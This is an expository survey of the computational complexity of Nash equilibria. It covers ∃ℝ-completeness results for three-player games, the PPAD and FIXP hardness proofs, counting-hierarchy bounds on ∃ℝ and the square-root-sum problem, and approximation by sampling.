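We begin by turning every condition into an equation. Schaefer and colleagues replace the inequality x < y with (y − x)z² = 1, which some real z satisfies exactly when x < y, because z² cannot be negative. The condition "f = 0 or g = 0" becomes fg = 0. Extra variables then reduce the degree. For example, setting w = z² turns the cubic equation (y − x)z² = 1 into the quadratic equations w = z² and (y − x)w = 1. Deciding whether a system of quadratic equations with whole-number coefficients has a real solution is therefore ∃ℝ-complete.

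The unknowns will become probabilities, so solutions have to lie between 0 and 1. Some systems of equations have only very large solutions, with exponentially many digits. But there is a limit to how large the smallest solution can be, so we can scale it down. Repeated squaring lets us write the tiny scaling factor using only a few equations. Schaefer proved that deciding whether a system has a solution stays ∃ℝ-hard even if we know in advance that it either has none or has one within distance 1 of the origin. Berthelsen and Hansen use a variant in which that solution's coordinates are all positive, are at most 1/2 each, and add up to at least 1/2 but less than 1.

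Now take the equation 2x² = 1. The second and third players choose strategy A with probabilities x and y, and strategy B otherwise. The probability that both choose A is xy, so an amount that is 1 if both choose A and −1 otherwise has an expected value of xy − (1 − xy) = 2xy − 1. To get x² from xy, we need x = y, so we also use an amount that is 1 if only the second player chooses A, −1 if only the third does, and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is x − y.

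The first player bets on these two amounts, and can bet for or against either one. The payoffs are as follows.

| First player's bet | Both choose A | Only the second player chooses A | Only the third player chooses A | Both choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For 2xy − 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Against 2xy − 1 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| For x − y | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Against x − y | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The table gives the first player's payoff. The other two players each get minus half that number, so the payoffs always add up to 0.

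Suppose x = y = 1/√2, which solves both equations. Then every bet has an expected payoff of 0, so the first player cannot gain by switching. If the first player chooses each of the four bets with probability 1/4, the bets for and against cancel out, and the other two players cannot change their expected payoffs either. These strategies form an equilibrium in which everyone's expected payoff is 0.

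Conversely, suppose some equilibrium gives everyone 0. Then no bet has a positive expected payoff, because otherwise the first player would switch to it. Since neither the bet for 2xy − 1 nor the bet against it has a positive expected payoff, 2xy − 1 must equal 0. In the same way, x − y = 0, so x solves the original equation.

If we start with 2x² = 3 instead, no probability solves the equation. The first amount becomes −1 if both choose A and −3 otherwise, so betting against it always wins at least 2. The game still has an equilibrium, by Nash's theorem. In one equilibrium, the first player makes this bet and the other two choose A, so the payoffs are 2, −1 and −1.

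The same construction works for any system. The second player has one strategy for each variable and one more to make the probabilities add up to 1, and the third player has a copy of the same strategies. The first player has two bets for each equation. In every equilibrium the first player's payoff is 2u and the other two players each get −u. The value of u cannot be negative, because the first player can always get 0 by mixing all the bets equally. The system has a solution exactly when some equilibrium has u = 0.

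A fast algorithm for deciding whether a three-player game has an equilibrium that gives every player at least 0 could be used to solve every problem in ∃ℝ quickly. The same is true of a fast algorithm for deciding whether some equilibrium gives every player at most 0. Both results hold even if the algorithm works only on zero-sum games.

This proof needs at least three players, because with a single opponent there is no product xy to bet on.

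### Sets of equilibria with any shape

If we remove the bets on x − y from the example, every pair with xy = 1/2 gives an equilibrium. These pairs form a curve, part of a hyperbola, from x = 1/2 and y = 1 to x = 1 and y = 1/2. In a two-player game the conditions for given supports are linear, so the set of equilibria consists of flat pieces.

A real algebraic variety is the set of real solutions to a system of polynomial equations. In *Universality of Nash Equilibria* (2003), Ruchira Datta proved that every such set is equivalent to the set of fully mixed equilibria (those in which every player uses every strategy) of some three-player game. The game can instead have more players with only two strategies each. Nash and Alberto Tognoli had proved, in work unrelated to games, that every smooth closed shape without edges is equivalent to a real algebraic variety. So some game has a set of fully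 mixed equilibria shaped like a sphere, another has one shaped like the surface of a doughnut, and so on in any number of dimensions.

The set of all equilibria of a three-player game can therefore be as complicated to describe as any set defined by polynomial equations.

### Which questions are complete

Schaefer and Štefankovič obtained the first ∃ℝ-completeness result about equilibria. They showed that it is ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether a three-player game has an equilibrium in which no player uses any strategy with probability above 1/2. If the probabilities are treated as coordinates, such an equilibrium is a point in a box around the origin.

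Schaefer and Štefankovič's proof starts with a function that maps a ball to itself and has polynomial coordinates. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a function has a fixed point, a point it maps to itself. But they showed that deciding whether it has one inside a smaller ball around the centre is ∃ℝ-hard. They then used a method by Etessami and Yannakakis to turn the function into a three-player game. That method builds a ten-player game as an intermediate step, which the betting game later made unnecessary.

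Garg and colleagues extended the result to four more questions:

- whether a game has more than one equilibrium;
- whether it has one in which each player gets at least h;
- whether it has one that uses every strategy on a given list;
- whether it has one that uses only strategies on a given list.

Their proof of the result about payoffs adds a way to punish players who put too much probability on one strategy. Their two-player illustration starts with a game in which all payoffs are positive and adds h to every payoff. Then, for each strategy j of the opponent, a player gets an extra copy of all their original strategies. Each copied strategy pays its original amount, without the added h, plus 2h if the opponent plays j. If the opponent plays j with probability yⱼ, the copy's expected bonus is 2hyⱼ, which exceeds h exactly when yⱼ is above 1/2.

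Once the opponent plays j too often, the player prefers a copy. The opponent then gets −1 from any original strategy, so they switch to copies too, and both players get 0. The only equilibria that give both players at least h are therefore the original game's equilibria in which no strategy has probability above 1/2. Garg and colleagues extended this construction to three players, then reduced deciding whether an equilibrium with such payoffs exists to deciding whether a game has a second equilibrium.

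Bilò and Mavronicolas added many more questions to the list, including the question about the best equilibrium. Berthelsen and Hansen then studied three-player zero-sum games. The table lists these results for three-player games.

| Is there an equilibrium … | Any three-player game | Zero-sum games | First result for three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| in which no probability is above 1/2? | ∃ℝ-complete | ∃ℝ-complete | Schaefer and Štefankovič |
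| besides one that always exists? | ∃ℝ-complete | ∃ℝ-complete | Garg and colleagues |
| that gives each player at least h? | ∃ℝ-complete | ∃ℝ-complete | Garg and colleagues |
| that uses all, or only, the strategies on a list? | ∃ℝ-complete | ∃ℝ-complete | Garg and colleagues |
| that gives each player at most h? | ∃ℝ-complete | ∃ℝ-complete | Bilò and Mavronicolas |
| with a total payoff of at least, or at most, k? | ∃ℝ-complete | trivial | Bilò and Mavronicolas |
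| in which each player uses at least, or at most, k strategies? | ∃ℝ-complete | ∃ℝ-complete | Bilò and Mavronicolas |
| that is not Pareto-optimal? | ∃ℝ-complete | trivial | Bilò and Mavronicolas |
| that is not strong? | ∃ℝ-complete | ∃ℝ-complete | Bilò and Mavronicolas |
| that is Pareto-optimal? | ∃ℝ-complete | trivial | Berthelsen and Hansen |
| that is strong? | ∃ℝ-complete | open in 2020 | Berthelsen and Hansen |

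In a zero-sum game, no player's payoff can rise without another's falling, so every equilibrium is Pareto-optimal. The two questions about Pareto-optimality are therefore trivial, as is the one about total payoffs.

The result about strong equilibria corrects an earlier claim by Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm that deciding whether a game has a strong equilibrium is NP-complete. They based membership in NP on a polynomial-time method for checking whether a given profile with rational probabilities is a strong equilibrium. But this method proves membership only if every game with a strong equilibrium has one that can be written in polynomially many digits. Berthelsen and Hansen point out that a game's strong equilibria may all be irrational, and that even rational ones may need exponentially many digits.

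Berthelsen and Hansen still used the idea behind the checking method to avoid a difficulty in proving that the problem is in ∃ℝ. Whether an equilibrium is strong depends on every possible joint change of strategies, but the existential theory of the reals allows only statements that certain numbers exist, not that all numbers have some property.

They also proved that deciding whether a game has any irrational equilibrium is ∃ℝ-hard. Deciding whether it has a rational one may be a very different kind of problem, because it is connected to the existential theory of the rational numbers. When they wrote, nobody knew whether any algorithm could decide that theory, even with unlimited time. That question is a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results OpenAI released in October, includes a paper on it.

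Symmetric games, in which all players have the same strategies and payoffs, are no easier. Turning an arbitrary two-player game into a symmetric one is simple, but Christos Papadimitriou had remarked that, surprisingly, nobody knew how to do it for three players. Garg and colleagues did it by first building a symmetric game with three strategies in which every symmetric equilibrium uses all of them. They then expanded each strategy into the full strategy set of one of the original players, and put the original payoffs into cells that the small game had left free. In every symmetric equilibrium of the expanded game, each player gives some probability to the strategies of each original player. Rescaling each of these three groups of probabilities to sum to 1 gives an equilibrium of the original game.

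Nash proved that every symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium. Deciding whether such a game also has a non-symmetric equilibrium is NP-complete for two players, and Berthelsen and Hansen proved that it is ∃ℝ-complete for three or more.

### What completeness adds to NP-hardness

An ∃ℝ-complete problem is NP-hard, because ∃ℝ contains NP. For the questions in the table, NP-hardness mostly followed already from the two-player results, by adding a dummy player. Completeness also means that, up to polynomial-time reductions, these questions are all as hard as each other and as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution.

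∃ℝ-completeness does not prove that these problems are harder than NP. If any one of them, such as deciding whether a three-player game has a second equilibrium, had short certificates, then every problem in ∃ℝ would too, including the art gallery problem, and ∃ℝ would equal NP. Schaefer and colleagues write that nobody can rule this out, but that most researchers consider it unlikely.

A list of supports is no longer enough as a certificate, because checking it means solving polynomial equations. Probabilities rounded to a reasonable number of digits can show that no player gains much by deviating, but not that an exact equilibrium with the required property exists nearby. Even comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, a comparatively simple problem that is also in ∃ℝ, has no known short certificate.

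### From polynomial space to the counting hierarchy

An upper bound on a problem's difficulty comes from an algorithm, or from showing that the problem belongs to some class. For decades, the best upper bound for ∃ℝ was PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. Solving Sokoban puzzles is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. John Canny proved in 1988 that ∃ℝ lies inside PSPACE, and according to Schaefer and colleagues, little more was known in 2024 than that ∃ℝ lies between NP and PSPACE.

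Theorists have proved a better bound using a smaller class called the counting hierarchy (CH). Its first level, PP, contains questions about whether more than half of all bit strings of a given length pass a polynomial-time test. One example is whether most assignments make a formula true.

PP contains NP. One proof adds an extra bit to each assignment of a formula's variables. If the bit is 0, the resulting string passes, and if it is 1, the string passes only when the assignment makes the formula true. Exactly half of the strings pass because their extra bit is 0, so more than half pass if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

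At the second level, the test may itself involve first-level questions. One second-level problem is whether, for most strings y, most strings z pass a test that depends on both. Each further level adds another round of counting, and the counting hierarchy is all the levels together. It lies inside PSPACE because a computer can go through the strings one at a time and keep only one running count per level.

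Andrews, Garg and Schost proved in *Hilbert's Nullstellensatz is in the Counting Hierarchy* (February 2026) that deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a complex solution is in the counting hierarchy. Deciding whether it has a real solution is harder, because a method must also determine which of the complex solutions are real. *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (June 2026) listed as an open question whether the counting hierarchy contains ∃ℝ.

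Two proofs that ∃ℝ is contained in CH followed within days of each other. Meiburg's *∃ℝ ⊂ CH* (2026) presents a proof that ChatGPT developed in conversations ending on 29 September. ChatGPT wrote nearly all of the paper, and Meiburg says a group of researchers is working through the proof to write a proper exposition. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a collection that includes a very similar proof, dated 4 October.

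Meiburg's paper puts ∃ℝ in the fourth level of the hierarchy, and OpenAI's paper puts it in the 26th. Both results also cover statements that alternate a fixed number of times between "there are real numbers" and "for all real numbers".

The simplest version of the proof in Meiburg's paper uses F, the sum of the squares of the equations' left-hand sides. F is never negative, and it is 0 exactly at a solution. If there is no solution, F always stays above a certain tiny positive number. The proof adds a very small multiple of x⁶ to F for each variable x. With n variables, the new function has 5ⁿ critical points, where all its slopes are 0, counting complex ones and repetitions. The system has a real solution exactly when F is below the tiny number at some real critical point.

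With ten variables there are already 9,765,625 critical points, so an algorithm cannot check them one by one in polynomial time. Instead, the proof assigns a value to every point and multiplies the values together. A real point gets a negative value if F is small enough there and a positive one otherwise. The non-real points come in pairs with values a + bi and a − bi, whose product a² + b² is never negative. Leaving aside zero values, which need separate treatment, the whole product is therefore negative exactly when F is small enough at an odd number of real points.

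An even number of qualifying points would not make the product negative, so the proof adds a guessed list of conditions that only one qualifying point meets. A list of polynomial length is always enough, because one can choose each condition to remove at least half of the remaining points. If some list makes the product negative, the system has a solution.

The product is a whole number with exponentially many digits, so a polynomial-time algorithm cannot write it down. The algorithm can, however, use the counting hierarchy to find the sign or any particular digit. Adding exponentially many bits and comparing the sum with a threshold is a majority question, and the multiplications and divisions in the proof take only a fixed number of rounds of such questions.

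Every ∃ℝ-complete question in the table therefore belongs to the fourth level of the counting hierarchy. If any of them were PSPACE-hard, all of PSPACE would be contained in that level too, which theorists do not expect. The lower bound is still NP-hardness, and whether the questions are in NP remains open. The new bound also doesn't provide a practical way to answer them, because even the first level of the hierarchy contains NP.

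## The difficulty of finding any equilibrium at all

The last two sections were about whether a game has an equilibrium with some special property, and the answer can be no. If any equilibrium will do, Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists, and the only task is to find it.

### Why NP-hardness doesn't fit

A search problem is total if every input has a solution. *On total functions, existence theorems and computational complexity* (Megiddo and Papadimitriou, 1991) studies TFNP, the class of total search problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Examples include finding the prime factors of a whole number and finding an equilibrium of a two-player game.

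Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is unlikely to be NP-hard, because NP would then equal coNP. A reduction from satisfiability would turn each formula into a game, and any equilibrium of a game built from an unsatisfiable formula would be a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. To check the proof, a verifier would build the game, check the equilibrium and apply the reduction's procedure for reading off an answer. No satisfiable formula could pass this check, because the procedure would return a satisfying assignment from every equilibrium of its game.

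The argument uses only the facts that an equilibrium always exists and that a computer can check one quickly. It therefore applies to every problem in TFNP, as Papadimitriou pointed out in *The Complexity of the Parity Argument* (1994). Finding an ε-equilibrium of a game with three or more players is also in TFNP, because there is always one whose probabilities are short fractions.

Theorists do not expect TFNP to have complete problems, so they cannot replace NP-hardness with "as hard as everything in TFNP". There is no way to list the problems in the class, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary checking procedure accepts some solution for every input. Papadimitriou instead grouped the problems by the reason a solution exists.

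### The end of the line

Suppose that every node of a finite directed graph has at most one arrow going in and at most one going out. The graph then consists of separate paths and loops. If some node has an arrow out but none in, it starts a path, which must end at another node.

In the end-of-the-line problem, the nodes are all the strings of n bits. The input is two circuits, S and P, which compute a possible successor and a possible predecessor of each string. There is an arrow from x to y if S(x) = y and P(y) = x. The string of n zeros has an arrow out and none in. The task is to find any other node at the start or end of a path.

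With three bits, the arrows might be 000 → 101 → 010 and 111 → 001. The correct answers are 010, 111 and 001. With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ nodes, but circuits with a few thousand gates can describe all the arrows. Following the path from the all-zeros string always leads to an answer, but it can take about 10³⁰ steps.

PPAD is the class of total search problems that reduce to the End-of-the-Line problem. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and every problem in PPAD reduces to it. If P = NP, every problem in PPAD is easy, because its solutions are easy to check. The converse is not known to hold, so PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. Roughgarden writes that theorists believe finding an equilibrium is of intermediate difficulty, between polynomial time and NP-hardness.

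There is some evidence that PPAD is hard. Finding an approximate fixed point of a function is a PPAD-complete task, and it takes exponential time for any algorithm that can only evaluate the function at chosen points. Researchers have also shown that PPAD contains hard problems if two cryptographic assumptions hold, one about solving noisy linear equations and one about repeated squaring modulo a large number.

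### From a game to a path

Nash proved his theorem with a function from mixed-strategy profiles to mixed-strategy profiles. It raises the probability of every strategy that would give a player a higher payoff than their current average, then rescales the player's probabilities so that they add up to 1. If a player uses strategy j with probability xⱼ and would gain gⱼ by switching to it (counted as 0 if negative), the new probability is (xⱼ + gⱼ)/(1 + the sum of that player's gains).

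In the hunters' game, suppose everyone plays Stag with probability 1/2. Stag then has an expected payoff of 0.75 and Hare a payoff of 1, for an average of 0.875. Hare's gain over the average is 0.125, so the function lowers the probability of Stag from 0.5 to 0.5/1.125, about 0.444. The function leaves a profile unchanged exactly when no strategy has a positive gain, so its fixed points are the Nash equilibria. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but does not show how to find one.

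Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, turned the search for an equilibrium into an end-of-the-line problem. Their proof divides the space of strategy profiles into tiny cells and labels each corner with the strategy whose probability Nash's function lowers most. If a cell's corners include a label for every strategy of some player, each of that player's probabilities falls or stays the same somewhere in the cell. The changes in that player's probabilities always add up to zero and vary little within a tiny cell, so they must all be close to zero. The other players' probabilities also barely change, because each label marks the largest fall among all players' strategies. Every point in the cell is therefore an approximate equilibrium.

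A rule by van der Laan and Talman moves from one cell to a neighbouring cell, starting near the profile in which everyone plays their first strategy. Each cell has at most one successor and one predecessor, both easy to compute. Apart from the starting cell, every cell where a path begins or ends contains approximate equilibria. Finding an ε-equilibrium is therefore in PPAD for any fixed number of players.

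### From a path to a function

To prove that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, Daskalakis and colleagues also had to turn any end-of-the-line problem into a game. They first draw the problem's graph inside a cube.

They divide the cube into exponentially many tiny cubes and assign each a colour from 0 to 3. The colour determines how a function moves the point at the tiny cube's centre. Colours 1, 2 and 3 move it slightly along the first, second or third axis, and colour 0 moves it back along all three. These four moves add up to zero, so the function can have a fixed point only near a corner where all four colours meet.

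Most of the cube's interior has colour 0. Each path of the graph becomes a line through the interior that never comes close to itself or another line. The tiny cubes touching the line have colours 1, 2 and 3 and separate it from colour 0. All four colours meet only at the ends of lines. The line from the all-zeros string starts at a corner of the cube, where the colours on the cube's faces prevent all four from meeting. Finding a place where the four colours meet therefore means finding an end of a path other than the all-zeros string.

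### Small games as gates

The next step is to build a game that calculates this function. Each player has two strategies, 0 and 1, and the probability of playing 1 represents a number between 0 and 1. Small groups of players act as gates that add, subtract, multiply or compare these numbers.

The gate for multiplication has two input players, an output player and a helper. The helper chooses between two bets:

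- strategy 0 pays 1 if both inputs play 1, and nothing otherwise;
- strategy 1 pays 1 if the output plays 1, and nothing otherwise.

The output player gets 1 for choosing a different strategy from the helper and 0 for choosing the same one.

Suppose the inputs play 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. In equilibrium, the output player must then play 1 with probability exactly 0.3, which is the expected payoff of the helper's strategy 0. If the output player played 1 with probability 0.4, the helper's strategy 1 would have an expected payoff of 0.4, so the helper would always choose it, and the output player would switch to always playing 0. If the probability were 0.2, the helper would always choose strategy 0, and the output player would switch to always playing 1. At 0.3, the helper plays each strategy half the time, so the output player has no reason to change.

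The gate also works in approximate equilibria. A profile is a well-supported ε-equilibrium if no player uses a strategy whose expected payoff is more than ε below that of another available strategy. With ε = 0.01, the gate's output must lie between 0.29 and 0.31. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time procedure converts any sufficiently accurate ε-equilibrium into a well-supported one, so the two kinds of equilibrium are equally hard to compute.

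Other payoffs give other gates. If the helper's strategy 0 pays 1 for each input that plays 1, the output is the sum of the inputs, up to a maximum of 1. If strategy 0 pays a fixed 0.7, the output is always 0.7. None of these gates affects its inputs' payoffs, so the output of one can serve as the input of another.

Connecting a circuit's output back to its input forces the input, in every equilibrium, to be a fixed point of the function the circuit computes. For example, suppose player X plays 1 with probability x and another player copies X. Further gates multiply the two players' probabilities to get x² and subtract it from 1. If X's own gate copies the result, every equilibrium has x = 1 − x², so x = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618.

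In the game for the cube, the probabilities of three players are the coordinates of a point. Comparison gates extract the binary digits of the coordinates, and logic gates use them to compute the colour of the tiny cube containing the point. That colour determines a small move, which is fed back into the three players' probabilities. In equilibrium the moves must cancel out.

A comparison gate can give any output when its two inputs are equal, and no game can prevent this. A point on the boundary between two tiny cubes could therefore get the wrong colour. Daskalakis and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating the move at many nearby points and averaging the results, so that the few points on a boundary have little effect.

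### Folding many players into a few

The gate game has many players, but each one's payoff depends on at most three others. The remaining step is to represent it by a game with only a few players, whose payoff table is small enough to write down.

Daskalakis and colleagues colour the gate players so that two of them get different colours if one affects the other, or if both affect the same third player. Ten colours are enough when each player has at most three links. They then create one new player for each colour, whom we can call a manager. Each manager names one gate player of their colour and chooses 0 or 1 for that player. The manager receives that player's payoff if the other managers happen to name everyone else who affects it.

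Managers might name only the gate players with the best payoffs. To prevent this, the construction numbers the gate players of each colour and pairs up the managers in a high-stakes game. If both managers in a pair name players with the same number, one gains M and the other loses M. Each must therefore choose almost evenly among the numbers, or the other could exploit the pattern. With 100 gate players per colour and M = 10,000, a manager names each one with a probability between 0.0099 and 0.0101.

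The chase depends only on which gate player a manager names, so the choice between 0 and 1 depends only on that gate player's own payoffs. If a manager names X and strategy 1 with probability 0.003, and X and strategy 0 with probability 0.007, then X plays 1 with probability 0.3 in the gate game. An equilibrium of the managers' game therefore gives an equilibrium of the gate game, which gives a fixed point, which gives an end of a path.

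### From four players to two

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005), in *The complexity of computing a Nash equilibrium*, first proved the theorem for games with four or more players. Chen and Deng extended it to three players within weeks, as did Daskalakis and Papadimitriou independently. Bubelis had shown in the 1970s that three-player games are as hard as games with any larger number of players, but nobody followed this up for three decades.

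Two-player games looked easier, since they always have an equilibrium with rational probabilities and linear programming helps to find it. Daskalakis and his co-authors had conjectured that a polynomial-time algorithm existed for two-player games. But a few months after the first version of the Daskalakis proof appeared, Chen and Deng proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players as well. The 2009 paper obtains the same result by a small change to its own construction.

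Two managers are enough because the construction can avoid multiplying one unknown number by another. A helper's payoff is then a sum of separate amounts, one for each input, so a single manager can act for all the inputs. One manager acts for all the players that represent numbers, and the other acts for all the helpers.

These hardness results require a very small ε, whose number of digits can grow with the size of the game. If ε is a constant such as 1/100, much faster algorithms exist.

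### Exact equilibria and FIXP

With three or more players, a game may have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, so a computer cannot print one in full. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, introduced the class FIXP to describe the problem of finding an exact equilibrium. FIXP contains the search problems whose solutions are the fixed points of a function that maps a region such as a cube to itself. A circuit must be able to compute the function using only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, and taking the larger or smaller of two numbers. Nash's function, whose fixed points are the game's equilibria, uses only these operations, so finding an exact equilibrium is in FIXP.

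Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding an equilibrium is FIXP-complete for games with three or more players, so any problem in FIXP reduces to finding an equilibrium of some three-player game. They also proved that FIXP becomes equal to PPAD if the circuits that define it may add, take maximums and multiply by constants, but not multiply two unknowns. Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, accordingly presents two-player games as the typical problem for PPAD and games with three or more players as the typical problem for FIXP.

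A computer can still calculate an irrational equilibrium to a chosen number of digits. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that finding these digits is in PSPACE, and the new bound on ∃ℝ improves this. To find an equilibrium, we can ask whether one exists in which the first probability is at most 1/2, keep halving the remaining range until we have enough digits, and then do the same for the next probability. Each question is in ∃ℝ and the number of questions is polynomial, so the new bound puts the search in the counting hierarchy.

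### Almost in equilibrium, or close to one

A strategy profile can approximate an equilibrium either by being an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, or by having all its probabilities within a small distance δ of those in an exact equilibrium. An ε-equilibrium can be far from any exact equilibrium, which Etessami and Yannakakis compare to a physical system whose forces almost balance far from its resting position.

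A profile close enough to an exact equilibrium is always an ε-equilibrium, and the required distance can be written with only polynomially many digits. But an ε-equilibrium can be far from every exact equilibrium. Suppose a player gets 1 for strategy A and 0.999 for strategy B, whatever the other players do. An ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.001 can have this player always playing B, but in every exact equilibrium the player never plays B.

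In two-player games, every ε-equilibrium is within any chosen distance δ of an exact equilibrium if ε is small enough. An ε with polynomially many digits suffices.

With three or more players, ε may need exponentially many digits to guarantee that an ε-equilibrium is near an exact one. For example, about 120 players acting as multiplication gates can square 1/2 thirty times, which gives 1/2^(2³⁰). Suppose another player can choose either a payoff of 0 or a bet that pays 1 if the last output player plays 1. In an exact equilibrium this player always takes the bet, because its expected payoff is slightly above 0. But a player who always refuses it loses only 1/2^(2³⁰) on average, and ruling that out would take an ε with hundreds of millions of decimal digits. Etessami and Yannakakis found three-player games that have a single equilibrium but also have an ε-equilibrium, for a similarly tiny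 ε, that is almost as far from it as possible.

### Comparing sums of square roots

In the square-root-sum problem, we are given positive whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ and k, and must decide whether √a₁ + … + √aₙ is at most k. For example, √45 + √28 is about 11.9997, so it is at most 12. The sum √1275 + √1176 is even closer to a whole number, at about 0.0000015 less than 70. The problem comes up whenever a program compares lengths, such as when it checks whether a tour through points on a map is within a length limit.

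A game can encode this comparison. Dividing both sides of the first example by 24 gives a comparison of √(45/576) + √(28/576) with 1/2. A gate can force a player X to play 1 with probability √(45/576), about 0.2795. The helper chooses between a fixed payoff of 45/576 and a bet that pays 1 if X and a copy of X both play 1. X again gets 1 for choosing differently from the helper. In equilibrium both options must give the helper the same expected payoff, so x² = 45/576, where x is the probability that X plays 1. A second gate forces another player, Y, to play 1 with probability √(28/576), about 0.2205.

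Finally, a judge chooses between strategy 0, which pays a fixed 1/2, and strategy 1, which pays 1 for each of X and Y that plays 1. Strategy 1 has an expected payoff of about 0.499988, so in an exact equilibrium the judge always plays 0. If the sum of the roots were slightly above 12, the judge would always play 1. Knowing the judge's equilibrium probability to within 0.4 is therefore enough to tell whether the sum exceeds 12. An ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.0001 would not settle this, because it allows the judge to play either strategy.

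Etessami and Yannakakis proved that the square-root-sum problem reduces to approximating an equilibrium of a three-player game, even if the game has only one equilibrium and the permitted error is any constant below 1/2. The reduction still holds if we know in advance that every player uses every strategy in that equilibrium, whereas a two-player equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time once its supports are known. They also proved that computing a single binary digit of the equilibrium is #P-hard if the digit can be exponentially far into the binary expansion.

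Whether the square-root-sum problem is in P, or even in NP, has been an open question since the 1970s. The difficulty is with near ties, where the sum is very close to the whole number it is compared with. If polynomially many digits were always enough to tell the two apart, a computer could calculate the roots to that accuracy and compare, but the proven bounds guarantee only that exponentially many digits are enough. Exact ties are easy to check. Elder (2026) explains in *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility* that a sum of square roots of positive whole numbers can equal a whole number only if all the numbers under the roots are perfect squares.

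Elder cites a theorem by Stefan Steinerberger that the sum of k square roots of integers up to N can come within about 1/N^(c·∛k) of a whole number without equaling it, for some constant c > 0. A gap of that size can be written with only polynomially many digits, so the theorem does not rule out the simple method.

Earlier work by Eric Allender and his co-authors placed the problem in the counting hierarchy and implied an upper bound at its fourth level. Meiburg's paper of September 2026 lowers the bound to the second level with two algorithms. One runs in randomized polynomial time using answers to majority questions. The other is deterministic but needs answers to NP questions that may themselves involve majority questions.

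Both algorithms first reduce the problem to finding the sign of a whole number Z. A short list of additions, subtractions and multiplications defines Z, but Z can have exponentially many digits. Its remainder when divided by a short number is still easy to compute, because one can replace every intermediate result with its remainder. The new part of the proof shows how to recover the sign of Z from such remainders.

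For example, suppose Z is between −2 and 2, and let a and b be its remainders on division by 2 and 3. Then a/2 − b/3 differs from Z/2 − Z/3 = Z/6 by a whole number. If Z = 2, then a = 0 and b = 2, and the result is −2/3, which is 1/3 above −1. If Z = −2, then a = 0 and b = 1, and the result is −1/3, which is 1/3 below 0. For a very large Z, the paper uses a similar formula with exponentially many divisors, and the sum can be evaluated with majority questions. The sum may then be extremely close to a whole number, but doubling the distance repeatedly makes it large enough to tell whether the sum is above or below, which gives the sign of Z.

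These bounds do not give a polynomial-time algorithm or place the problem in NP. In a paper dated 25 November 2026, Elder still calls deciding the comparison in polynomial time a longstanding open problem. Elder also considered whether a linear programming algorithm that OpenAI had just released could help. The algorithm covers some problems with curved constraints, but not the natural formulation of the comparison when there is more than one root.

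The table shows how hard each task is and what its hardness depends on. The last row gives a question about choosing among equilibria for comparison.

| Task | Two players | Three or more players | Assumption behind the hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an ε-equilibrium, with ε as small as the input demands | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete | End of the line has no polynomial-time algorithm |
| Find an exact equilibrium | PPAD-complete | FIXP-complete | For two players, the same; for three or more, that some problem in FIXP is hard |
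| Find a profile within δ of an exact equilibrium | PPAD-complete | At least as hard as the square-root-sum problem | For two players, as for ε-equilibria; for three or more, that comparing sums of square roots takes more than polynomial time |
| Decide whether there is a second equilibrium | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete | P ≠ NP |

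## Settling for an approximately best equilibrium

Conitzer and Sandholm's proof that the best equilibrium is NP-hard to find depends on small differences in payoff. In their game for a formula with 100 variables, if both players mix equally over the 100 literals of an assignment that leaves some clause false, each gets 99 and could get 100 by switching to that clause. If we scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, the gain is only 0.01. So every assignment, whether or not it satisfies the formula, gives a 0.01-equilibrium with almost the highest payoff in the table, and finding one does not help to solve the formula.

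This proof therefore fails when ε is fixed. A fixed ε also allows a different kind of algorithm, because players who tolerate a loss of up to ε can use much simpler strategies.

### Sampling an equilibrium

In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta proved that every equilibrium of a two-player game has a simple approximation with nearly the same payoffs. To construct it, we draw k pure strategies at random from each player's equilibrium strategy, and each player then plays the drawn strategies in proportion to how often they were drawn. *Approximating the Existential Theory of the Reals* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2018) calls such a strategy k-uniform, meaning that all its probabilities are multiples of 1/k.

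Suppose each player has n strategies. The payoff of any given row against the column player's sampled strategy is an average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1, and its expected value is the row's payoff in the original equilibrium. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average falls from its expected value, the two differ by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2). The same bound applies to each column, so the probability that any of the 2n payoffs differs from its original value by more than ε/2 is at most 4n·e^(−kε²/2). This is below 1 once k exceeds 2·ln(4n)/ε², so at least one outcome of the draws keeps every payoff within ε/2 of its original value.

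With those draws, the row player uses only rows from the original support. By Nash's test, these rows all had the same payoff v, and no row had a higher one. Their payoffs are now at least v − ε/2, and no row's payoff is above v + ε/2, so the row player can gain at most ε by switching. The same is true of the column player. Each player's payoff has also changed by at most ε/2, so their total payoff has fallen by at most ε.

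This argument applies to every equilibrium, including the best one. An algorithm can therefore list all pairs of k-uniform strategies, discard those that are not ε-equilibria, and keep the one with the highest total payoff. That total is at most ε below the total of the best exact equilibrium. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2014), in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^{o(log n)}-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, point out that the list contains an approximation of every ε-equilibrium, so an algorithm can also search it for other properties.

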